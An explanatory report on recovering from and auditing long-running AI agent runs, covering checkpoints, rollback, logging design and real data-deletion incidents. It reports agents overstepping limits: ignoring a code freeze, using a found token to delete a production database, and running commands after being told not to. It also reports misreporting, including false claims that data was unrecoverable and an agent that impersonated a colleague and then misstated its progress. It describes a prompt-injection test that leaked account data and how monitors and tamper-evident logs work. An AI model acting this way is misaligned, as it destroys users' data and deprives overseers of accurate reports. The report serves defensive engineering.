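# Pausing, auditing, resuming and rolling back AI agents on multi-day tasks

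## What a multi-day agent run consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. Given a goal such as moving a program to a new database, it reads files, runs commands, edits code and contacts outside services until it finishes or something stops it. Some runs now last for days with little supervision.

Multi-day runs create problems that ten-minute runs mostly avoid. The machine may crash partway through, or the agent may make a mistake that is days old by the time anyone finds it. The person in charge may also want to stop the agent overnight, check its work, or discard the last six hours and try again. Software engineers have long handled such problems with logs, backups, version control and database transactions, and agent developers have borrowed most of these tools. How well the tools work depends on which parts of the run they cover, because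 restoring one part from a backup can leave the mistake's effects on another part in place.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. A second program, the harness, turns that text into action, as *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes. The harness sends the model a context containing the instructions, the earlier actions and their results. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to act. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model.

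An agent fixing a failing test, for example, first makes a tool call to run the test, and the harness returns the error message. With the error in its context, the model makes further calls to read the faulty file, change a line and rerun the test. A run of several days repeats this cycle thousands of times.

Some tools act on the machine where the agent works, and others act on a service elsewhere, such as a company's database or calendar. Agents often reach these services through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Many harnesses run the local tools inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a bad command from affecting the rest of the machine. Guo and colleagues describe sandboxing as optional, though, and an agent that runs directly on a developer's laptop lacks this protection.

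Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first put all these pieces of its hosted agent service into one container, so the run was lost if the container failed. The company's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how it then moved the harness and the session log out of the container. The log is an append-only record of everything that happened in the run. If a harness crashes now, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. If a container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can request a new container.

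### Three places where the state of a run sits

The first is the agent's context, the text that the model can see at a given step. A long run exceeds the context's maximum length, so harnesses replace old messages with a summary or drop old tool results. Anthropic calls these choices irreversible, and nobody can be sure which details a later step will need. A session log reduces this problem because the harness can fetch the original events from it. But the model works only from its context, so if a summary leaves out an important warning, the log helps only if something puts that warning back into the context.

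A run also includes the environment that the agent controls, which consists of files and running processes, ideally all inside the sandbox. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on fast sandbox checkpoints (saved states from which work can restart), treats files and process memory as two halves that depend on each other. Some agent systems reset the files with Git, the standard version-control tool, but leave the processes alone. A server that is still running may then have the contents of a file in memory after that file no longer exists.

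Everything else that the agent can change is outside the environment, so a payment, an email and a deleted cloud volume are external effects. Whoever runs the service owns the affected state, and the agent can access it only through the operations that the service offers, which may not include an undo. A test database inside the sandbox is part of the environment, while a customer database on a company server is external, even if the agent uses the same commands on both.

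*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run that involved all three. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

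In that case, the agent's context contained the false belief that Alex had received the question. The environment was missing the repository and the server. The outside world had a renamed account and a stray message. Restoring the agent to the moment before its mistake would remove the false belief, but the account would still have the wrong name.

### What pausing, resuming, rollback and compensation restore

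Pausing stops the loop and keeps enough state for the work to continue later, but it does not undo anything the agent has done. It may also keep less than a user expects. On Cloudflare's cloud platform, agents hibernate when idle, and according to the company's *Long-running agents*, stored data and schedules survive hibernation while variables in memory, timers and open network requests do not. The outside world also keeps changing while an agent is paused, for example as colleagues edit the same database.

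Resuming starts the loop again from saved state. The harness has to rebuild the context, and Cloudflare describes three ways to do so: replay the whole conversation, load a short note written before the pause, or work from a structured plan that marks the current step. If the system also saved the sandbox, files and perhaps processes come back too. External effects stay as they were, which is usually desirable, but the resumed agent needs a record of them or it may send the same payment twice.

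Rollback returns the agent, its environment or both to an earlier checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and keeps information from the abandoned attempt in a separate memory. Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, restores the environment but leaves the context in place, adding a notice that a rollback has happened. Either way, the agent needs some account of the failed attempt, or it may repeat it. Restoring local state does not reverse a payment that has gone through. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit restored checkpoints, makes the same point about external services in general.

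Those can only be compensated for with a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund for a payment. Compensation needs preparation. A deleted database row can be restored only if its contents were saved, so Planarian copies the affected rows before it lets a change through and rejects requests it cannot reverse. A sent email cannot truly be reversed, and the agent can only send a second one. Guo and colleagues use "rollback" for both restoring the sandbox and taking compensating actions, but the two are worth distinguishing because they fail for different reasons.

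| Operation | Agent's context | Environment | Outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Keeps what the harness has stored | Keeps files if storage persists; may lose running processes | No effect |
| Resuming | Rebuilds it from the session log, a note or a plan | Reloads the last saved state, if there is one | No effect |
| Rollback | Returns it to a checkpoint, or keeps it and adds a notice | Returns it to a checkpoint | No effect |
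| Compensation | No effect by itself | Seldom necessary if a checkpoint exists | Offsets a change, if the service allows it |

Existing systems are weakest in the bottom right cell. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it examined and that undoing external effects is even rarer.

Even a perfect restore of the agent's own state may not be enough. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that such a restore would have been enough in 35. The main obstacle, ahead of external effects, was a faulty plan or policy that the restored agent would have carried out again, which they found in 56 runs. The runs were mostly short question-answering tasks, and a language model did the annotation, so the proportions may not carry over to multi-day work. But I think that in any design, going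 back to an earlier state helps only if something then goes differently.

### How long agents run

*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "long-running": being able to reason through many dependent steps, executing for hours or days, and keeping an identity and memory across tasks. The second matters most for recovery because changes accumulate for as long as the process executes.

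In one of the best-documented examples, dozens of Claude agents working in parallel wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over eleven days, from August 7 to 17, 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives the timeline. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic reported that earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state; the successful run used a platform that maintained a shared graph of theorem statements. A smaller project, on Vinogradov's three primes theorem, took three days on three personal subscriptions. Mistakes in mathematical runs like these do little harm, because the proof checker rejects wrong steps and a rejected proof doesn't delete anyone's data.

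Software projects have reached similar lengths. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes a multi-day run in which agents went through more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing to build a first-person-shooter game. Other deployments last a long time but consist of short sessions. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes five months in which a small computer started a fresh agent session five times a day. Each session worked on Holloran's code and opened pull requests, which are proposed changes that Holloran reviewed before merging them into the main copy of the code.

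Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in the company's coding tool was about 45 seconds. Multi-day runs do happen, but they are far longer than typical everyday use.

The often-cited "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task in a test suite takes a human expert, fits a curve relating an agent's success to that time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

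So an agent's running time can be longer or shorter than its time horizon. An agent may take only a few hours to finish work that would take a person a day, or run for three days on a long list of easy jobs. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The measure is also less reliable at the task lengths this report covers. In May 2026 METR added a notice that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

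### The arithmetic of a three-day run

An agent that works for three days without a break and makes a tool call every 20 seconds would make 12,960 calls. That pace is plausible, since the agent that renamed its account took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about one every 13 seconds. A run that waits overnight for a person's approval would make far fewer calls, and a team of agents working in parallel would make far more.

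Now suppose that each call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a destructive mistake, such as deleting the wrong directory, and that the calls are independent of one another. Write p for that chance and n for the number of calls. One call avoids a destructive mistake with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one destructive mistake is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.9999^12,960 ≈ 0.73, or about 73%.

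An agent that gets 9,999 out of 10,000 calls right is unlikely to make an error over a few dozen calls. The probability of at least one error passes one half after roughly 6,900 calls, a little over 38 hours into the run.

The value of p here is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 1 in 100,000 the chance falls to about 12%, and at 1 in a million to 1.3%. The true rate surely varies with the model, the task and the agent's permissions. Many calls only read a file and could not destroy anything.

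Real errors are not independent either. When METR looked at a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failures were concentrated in particular tasks. The agent succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Such clustering changes the result a great deal. For example, nine runs in ten might carry no risk, while in the tenth, perhaps because of a misleading instruction, each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying something. The average rate per call is still 1 in 10,000, but only about 10% of runs then suffer a destructive mistake, and those runs have about 13 each on average. The 73% figure illustrates how small risks add up, but it would be a poor forecast for any actual deployment.

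Errors also pass from one step to the next. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the failed result appeared after another 67% of the run. Nobody has shown that these proportions hold for runs of several days. If they did, the fault in a three-day run would occur around hour 13, and the failed result would appear two days and about 8,700 tool calls later.

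## Reported cases of agents deleting data

No published figure gives the true rate at which agents destroy data, so the arithmetic above assumed one. The evidence is a collection of stories, mostly from the people who lost the files. Five of them got wide coverage between July 2025 and November 2026, although one, about a television series, probably involved no agent. The stories are useful for their details about what the agent had access to, how long the deletion took and which copies survived.

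### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit ran commands that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the agent at the time. The project was under a "code and action freeze", a ban on changes to the live system, but the ban evidently did not cut off the agent's access. Beatrice Nolan reported the case in Fortune, drawing on Lemkin's posts about the test.

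The only explanation of what triggered the deletion comes from the agent. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had panicked after some database queries returned nothing and had ignored an instruction to wait for human approval.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data manually and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. The manual recovery does not show whether Replit's own rollback function would have worked too. But the data still existed, and someone who believed the agent might have stopped looking for it. Lemkin told Fortune that the next time an agent made such a statement, the right response would be to challenge it.

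### PocketOS: a volume and its backups in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test version of the system. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent then destroyed the company's production data.

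The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program's requests to a service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so both were gone nine seconds later.

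Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments, so every token was "effectively root". In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab attributed the problem partly to the choice of token. According to a published summary of the post, the agent used a token that covered the whole account, and Railway planned to make the choice of scope clearer. This suggests that narrower tokens existed and that customers could easily miss them.

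Reports also disagree about how much data was recovered, mainly because they date from different days. Crane published the original post more than 30 hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, the newest it could get, and Crane was helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* repeated this version. On Sunday, Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and got the data restored within 30 minutes. Good Morning America carried a statement from Cooper confirming this. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Railway said that it keeps disaster backups in addition to its customers' own.

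Railway restored the data, so the three-month gap was temporary. The 30 minutes are counted from when Cooper and Crane made contact, not from the deletion. Rental firms were without their recent records for at least 30 hours, including a Saturday morning when customers arrived to collect cars and the firms could not identify them.

After the stopgap restore, recent customers were missing from the PocketOS database but still existed at Stripe, the payment company, which continued to bill them. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. This is the gap between restored state and external effects described in the previous section, and it widens with the age of the backup.

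Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", a message listing the safety rules it had broken. Crane presented it as an admission on the record. Live Science cautioned that these systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. A model facing an owner who demands to know why it deleted a database would probably apologize whatever the cause. The rule the agent quoted also forbade only destructive *Git* commands that the user hadn't asked for. Deleting a cloud volume plainly violates the spirit of that rule, but its wording did not cover it. The request the agent sent to Railway, which Crane reproduced, is much better evidence of what went wrong.

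### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The only original source for the next case is a Reddit post from September 2026 that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the case at the time, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling, gives the fullest sequence of events.

A developer called Craig was repairing software that analyses historical stock-option data. Craig told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs caused no problems. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test environment called the mirror, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another location on the disk, and these pointed to Craig's live files.

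A Claude Code agent reportedly deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds while clearing out an old mirror. It deleted about 55,550 files in total, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The agent had treated junctions as real folders and followed them. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the deletion to a cleanup script that the agent had written.

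Craig's project had a Git repository, but it was on the same machine and the deletion damaged it too. The stored file contents and history were lost, but Git's index, which lists the files, survived, so Git could still display thousands of file names. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the history unrecoverable. People on Reddit suggested file-recovery software and Windows shadow copies, but InternetUA does not say whether Craig tried either.

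The agent misjudged which files the instruction protected. Nothing in the accounts suggests that it ignored the instruction, as the agent in Lemkin's case did. A more strongly worded warning would still not have explained what a junction was.

### William Baude's lecture notes

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Afterwards he found a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted the final version of the fall 2026 syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023, and that nobody could restore them. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces the message in Polish.

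That was wrong. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) credits Dropbox's version history, which keeps older copies outside the agent's reach. Cross is a weak source for that detail, but it is consistent with the other sources. The Claude model and interface involved have not been disclosed, so the destructive command and whatever prompted it remain unknown.

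Baude's case is the second in which an agent was too pessimistic about recovering data. This is likely because an agent can check only what its tools let it see, which may not include copies kept by another company. The company that stores the data is a better source.

### The television edit

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. The story spread quickly, with headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

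The broadcaster TV4 rejected an anonymous claim that an AI agent had deleted an entire season of a Swedish reality TV series. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first said that the cause was unclear, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026). TV4 then investigated and found human error at the production company and no AI involvement, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4 stands behind its investigation by name, while the anonymous claim has no log or command to support it. The investigation therefore outweighs the claim, and this case does not belong in a tally of agent failures.

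The data really was lost. Mastiff's backup had failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. The premiere has moved to 2027.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did an explicit instruction forbid it? | Could the agent reach the backups? | Could a person have intervened in time? | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes: a freeze, and a rule to wait for approval | Unclear | Unlikely; the agent wrote that it took seconds | Lemkin recovered the data manually |
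| PocketOS | Partly: the quoted rule covered Git commands | Yes, but not Railway's disaster backups | No: one request and no confirmation step | Railway restored the data by Sunday |
| 48,000 files | Yes: leave the originals alone | Yes, the local Git history | Barely, in 103 seconds | Nothing that the reports mention |
| Television edit | No agent, according to TV4 | The backup had failed | Not applicable | Raw footage only |
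| Baude | None reported | Not Dropbox's copies, according to Cross | No: Baude was at lunch | Dropbox had the files |

The backup column matters most. PocketOS and Baude recovered because another company held a copy that the agent's credentials gave no access to. Craig's only known backup was on the disk that the agent was clearing. A later section covers separately held backups.

Watching the screen would have helped little. Even if Craig had noticed the problem at once and killed the process halfway through, about 24,000 live files would already have been deleted. Slower deletions do happen. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google developer forum, Saw_Moe shared an agent's admission that a delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed a whole web application. A person could have stopped that command, but only if they knew what it was doing.

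Approving each command in advance gives a person more time, but the dangerous part of a command can be only a few characters long. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis, based on a log, of how Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The command listed three project folders and then `~/`, which stands for the user's entire home directory. Anyone approving it would have had to notice those two characters at the end of an otherwise ordinary cleanup command.

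### What vendors changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, he announced three changes: automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. Separation addresses the cause most directly, since Masad said that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

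An agent can still run commands in a planning mode that isn't properly enforced. According to Crane, a member of the Cursor team acknowledged a "critical bug" in Cursor's Plan Mode in December 2025. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands.

Railway's main change was to delay all deletions by 48 hours, according to a company post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Its web dashboard already held deleted volumes for that long, but delete requests sent by a program, such as the PocketOS agent's, took effect immediately. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, Railway also delays deleting a volume's backups. The company's connection for AI agents uses short-lived tokens instead of long-lived ones stored in a file on disk.

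Crane had asked instead for a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. A delay works even when a person approves the wrong thing, but only if someone notices within two days.

The safeguard also covers only events in Railway's own infrastructure. The company keeps a snapshot when a volume is deleted, but a command run inside a customer's database leaves the volume in place and doesn't trigger the safeguard. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted tables this way asked for the same rescue that PocketOS got. The reply called the two cases "two very different scenarios".

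Prisma, which makes database tools for programmers, announced on its blog that it had dropped the command for resetting a database from version 8 (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). This prevents one common way of wiping a database by accident, but an agent with full access to the database can still delete the data directly.

### What the reports cannot show

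The public cases lean towards severe losses, because someone who restores a folder from last night's backup has little to post about and readers choose which stories spread. Publicity may also help customers recover their data. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume to the same kind of request, though it is unclear whether an agent sent it. The customer asked in *Postgress volume lost* whether any snapshot survived, and a Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. PocketOS got its data back after a viral post and a conversation with the chief executive, but other customers may not get the same treatment.

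Most of the accounts also come from one side. Crane had lost a business's data and was consulting lawyers, and Railway had a product to defend. Craig's story has no second source. Formal incident records do not always correct this. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports "significant data loss" but does not mention the recovery. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated.

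Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security products for controlling agents, so it has a commercial reason to look hard for such cases and to count generously. Even an accurate count would not give a rate without the total number of agent sessions. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million sessions, and one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible is closer to a usable rate, but it does not separate mistakes from intended actions.

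For the same reason, these cases can't be used to rank models. Claude appears in three of the four cases that involved an agent, but that may only reflect how many people use it for this work. Gil also mentions two reports from July 2026 about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one from a developer who lost a production database and one from the investor Matt Shumer, who lost nearly all the files on a Mac.

These cases show that particular failures are possible. One agent used a credential it found, another followed a pointer out of its test folder, and a third kept its access during a freeze. An engineer can check for each of these failures without knowing how common it is.

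### From short tasks to multi-day runs

Most of these were small jobs. Renumbering pages takes minutes, and Crane described the PocketOS task as routine. But deletions should work the same way in longer runs, since a single request can remove a volume at any point.

The reported triggers were minor: a credential mismatch at PocketOS and an empty query result at Replit. An agent that works for three days will meet many such obstacles and come across more files containing forgotten tokens. A good record early in the run is weak evidence that later jobs will go well. Craig's agent finished ten jobs before the one that went wrong. Even if one job in twenty ended in disaster, ten clean jobs in a row would still happen about 60% of the time.

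People also take longer to notice a deletion in a long run. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, and Baude found out after lunch. In an unattended 72-hour run, a deletion in hour 10 might go unseen until the end, by which time Railway's 48-hour window would have been closed since hour 58. The window would also have closed for any other volume the agent deleted during the first day. The agent would meanwhile have kept working, perhaps building a replacement for the missing data, so restoring the old copy would mean merging it with two days of newer changes.

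Longer runs also leave more room for subtle data errors, which these cases hardly cover. A missing syllabus is obvious, and in two of the cases the agent itself reported the damage. But a script that rounds prices the wrong way or drops one record in a thousand leaves every file in place, so the damage is easier to miss. Routine backups then copy the bad data along with the good, and once the last clean backup expires, there may be no correct version left to restore.

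## Logging what the agent did

When someone finds wrongly rounded prices in a database on day three, the session log has to show which tool call caused them, what the data looked like before, and what the agent did next. The agent's context may no longer contain any of this, and its own explanation may be wrong. Lemkin's and Baude's agents, for example, wrongly told them that the data was gone for good.

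### Keeping the log apart from the agent

Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, keeps the session log outside both the harness and the sandbox, so the log survives if either fails. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the log contains every model call, tool call and result. The harness adds each event during the run with an operation called `emitEvent`, so after a crash the log should be missing at most the last event or two.

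The separation also helps with diagnosis. In Anthropic's original single-container design, engineers could watch only a live stream of events, where a bug in the harness, a dropped network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To find out more, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container. The container often held customer data, so Anthropic concluded that it essentially could not debug these failures.

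When a harness compresses an agent's context, it must still keep the full log. AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Anthropic's Lance Martin, gives the example of an agent repairing a parser. A test fails because the parser returns the wrong value for empty input. The harness later compresses the context into a summary that records only that the agent attempted changes and ran tests. If the log held only this summary, neither the agent nor an investigator could learn that a test had failed.

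A separate log preserves the original test result. The harness can fetch it with `getEvents`, which returns any chosen stretch of the log, such as the few events before a particular action. A person investigating the run needs the log even more than the agent does, because the model-written summary may have left out important details. The log lasts until the customer deletes the session.

### What one entry contains

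The entry below is an invented example. An agent is 31 hours into a database migration and deletes draft invoices that it considers obsolete.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 December 2026, 16:04:11 UTC | Lines the call up with other systems' logs |
| Run and branch | Run 417, branch 2 | Separates this attempt from an earlier one that someone rolled back |
| Call identifier | 5580 | Links the request to its result and to the database's own log |
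| Tool and arguments | `run_sql`: `DELETE FROM invoices WHERE status = 'draft'` | Shows exactly what the agent requested |
| State before | 1,912 matching rows, copied to snapshot 88 | Allows comparison and perhaps restoration |
| Credential | `migration-writer` (the name, not the secret) | Shows which permissions made the call possible |
| Approval | Grant 208, M. Ortiz, 15:58, for this exact command | Shows who allowed the call and what they allowed |
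| Result | 1,912 rows deleted | Shows what the database reported |

Recording the state before a call takes extra work because the harness has to read that state before it runs the call. For a file, it can store a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents that shows whether the file later changed. A hash can't restore the old contents, so the harness also needs to save a copy before a destructive call.

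A log entry that omits an action's arguments is nearly useless for recovery. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft on agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. An entry that met only this minimum could record that the agent deleted rows without identifying the table.

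At PocketOS, the credential field would not have stopped the deletion, but it would have shown immediately which token to revoke.

Approval is harder to record properly. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log includes a reference to a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorization server. The server's log shows that a person approved the same recipient and attachment four seconds before delivery. For another email, sent to a press address, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the server has no matching grant. Zhao treats this email as a violation of the firm's policy, even though someone may well have clicked "confirm", because the agent's log shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under a user's account, not that an authorized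 person approved the attachment for that recipient.

Zhao classifies a third email as undecidable because it has no identifier linking it to the other logs and a storage migration destroyed the server's records for that hour. Even complete records could not show what the approver understood.

### Recording the intention first and the outcome afterwards

In the invoice example, the harness should log every field except the result before it runs the command, so that a crash just after the deletion doesn't leave rows missing with no record of why. It should add the result once the command finishes, because otherwise nobody could tell from the log whether the command had succeeded.

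If the log records both the intention to make each call and the call's result, an investigator can tell after a crash which calls need checking. A call with no recorded intention never started, and a call with a recorded result was completed. A call with an intention but no result may or may not have taken effect, so someone has to check the affected system. In a run of 12,960 calls made one at a time, a crash leaves at most one call to check. The method works only if the harness waits until the intention is safely stored before making the call.

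Databases have long used write-ahead logging, which records an action before executing it. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026) applies this technique to agents at Meta. Every log entry has a position, a timestamp and a type. The system first adds an "Intent" entry containing the proposed action. Separate checking programs then add "Vote" entries, and another component adds "Commit" or "Abort". The system executes the action and adds a "Result" only after a "Commit". Each component can write only the entry types it has permission for, so the part that runs the model's code can be barred from voting for its own actions.

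Logging gives weaker guarantees for agents than for databases. A database's log lists the items that each transaction reads and writes, so the database can finish or reverse an interrupted transaction automatically. An agent's action, however, may be an arbitrary script. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that such actions have no fixed structure and no ready-made way to undo them. If the machine crashed while running a script, the log would contain the script but not the line it had reached.

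### What the agent reported, what the tool returned and what the machine did

An agent's messages and summaries are evidence of what it was attempting but poor evidence of what happened, because the model can write "all tests pass" without having run any. Tool results are better evidence of what happened, since they come from the program that did the work and the harness can log them before the model interprets them.

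But a tool result includes only what the tool outputs. If an agent runs a script, the harness records one command and whatever the script prints, while the script may start other programs and change thousands of files. A cleanup script the agent had written reportedly deleted the 48,218 lost files. The tool-call record could have shown a single successful command, while an operating-system log of file deletions would have had about 55,550 entries.

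*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that observes an agent without changes to the agent's code. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel, the core that controls access to files, processes and the network. One set of probes reads the messages between the agent and its model once the encryption software has decrypted them. Another records when the agent, or any program it started, opens a file, launches a process or makes a network connection.

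Connecting the two streams is the difficult part. AgentSight records which process started which, so it can trace a file change back through several scripts to the agent. It also looks for system events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both streams. A second language model then checks the combined trace for suspicious behaviour.

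In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build a C program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt got the agent to read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server by presenting this as a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. The test shows the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, which would matter a great deal over thousands of calls. Monitoring slowed Claude Code by 0.4% to 4.9% on three tasks, each run three times, with an average of 2.9%.

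A monitor on the agent's machine also has limits. An agent with administrator rights could presumably switch it off. And when the agent deletes a cloud volume, the local kernel records only a network connection, because the deletion happens on the provider's computers. The service that received the request has the best record of external effects.

### Tampering and missing entries

A log is weak evidence if the agent, or an employee with something to hide, can edit it. The usual protection is a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, each row's hash covers the previous row's hash, the row's sequence number and its content:

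hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n − 1), n, content(n))

If someone changes row 500, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to row 501. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break. Someone who controls the whole table can still forge a consistent chain by recomputing every later hash. To catch this, the operator has to regularly send the latest hash to storage the forger cannot alter.

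Even an intact hash chain cannot show that every event was logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system for long-running agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao therefore treats completeness as a separate question, to be tested against a record that the agent does not write. In the email case, that record is the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. The same comparison can expose invented entries, which a hash chain cannot do because a harness that writes a false entry also computes a valid hash for it.

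*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should sign a receipt of what it observed. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The owner can compare the receipts with the agent's log to find calls that the agent left out. The receipts would cover the external effects that a local observer misses, but only at services that agree to issue them. Until a service does, an investigator has to ask it for its ordinary access logs.

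### Secrets and common formats

A log that holds every tool result also holds every password and customer record that the agent has read. Managed Agents reduces the problem by keeping credentials for outside services in a vault. A proxy fetches them when it makes a call, so they never reach the sandbox or the harness and cannot enter the log from there. The vault does not protect secrets stored in files. If an agent opens a file containing a forgotten token, as the PocketOS agent did, the token becomes part of a tool result and enters the log.

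The harness can mask text that looks like a password or token before writing an entry, but it will miss secrets in unfamiliar formats. Encrypting the entries helps protect the secrets it misses. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator disclose individual events to an auditor.

*aiAuthZ* can wipe old personal data after the retention period and still verify the chain, because its row hashes cover fingerprints of the contents rather than the encrypted contents themselves. An auditor can then confirm that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but can no longer read the details. Any data repair that needs the old arguments has to happen before the wipe.

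Common formats make it easier to combine logs from different tools. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for tracing software, and Anthropic's developer kit for agents can export to it. It represents a run as timed steps called spans and defines fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the message history, including its tool calls and results, opt-in. That default protects privacy, but a team that keeps it may discover after an incident that its traces lack the contents it needs. The conventions still had "Development" status in April 2026, so field names may change.

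### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

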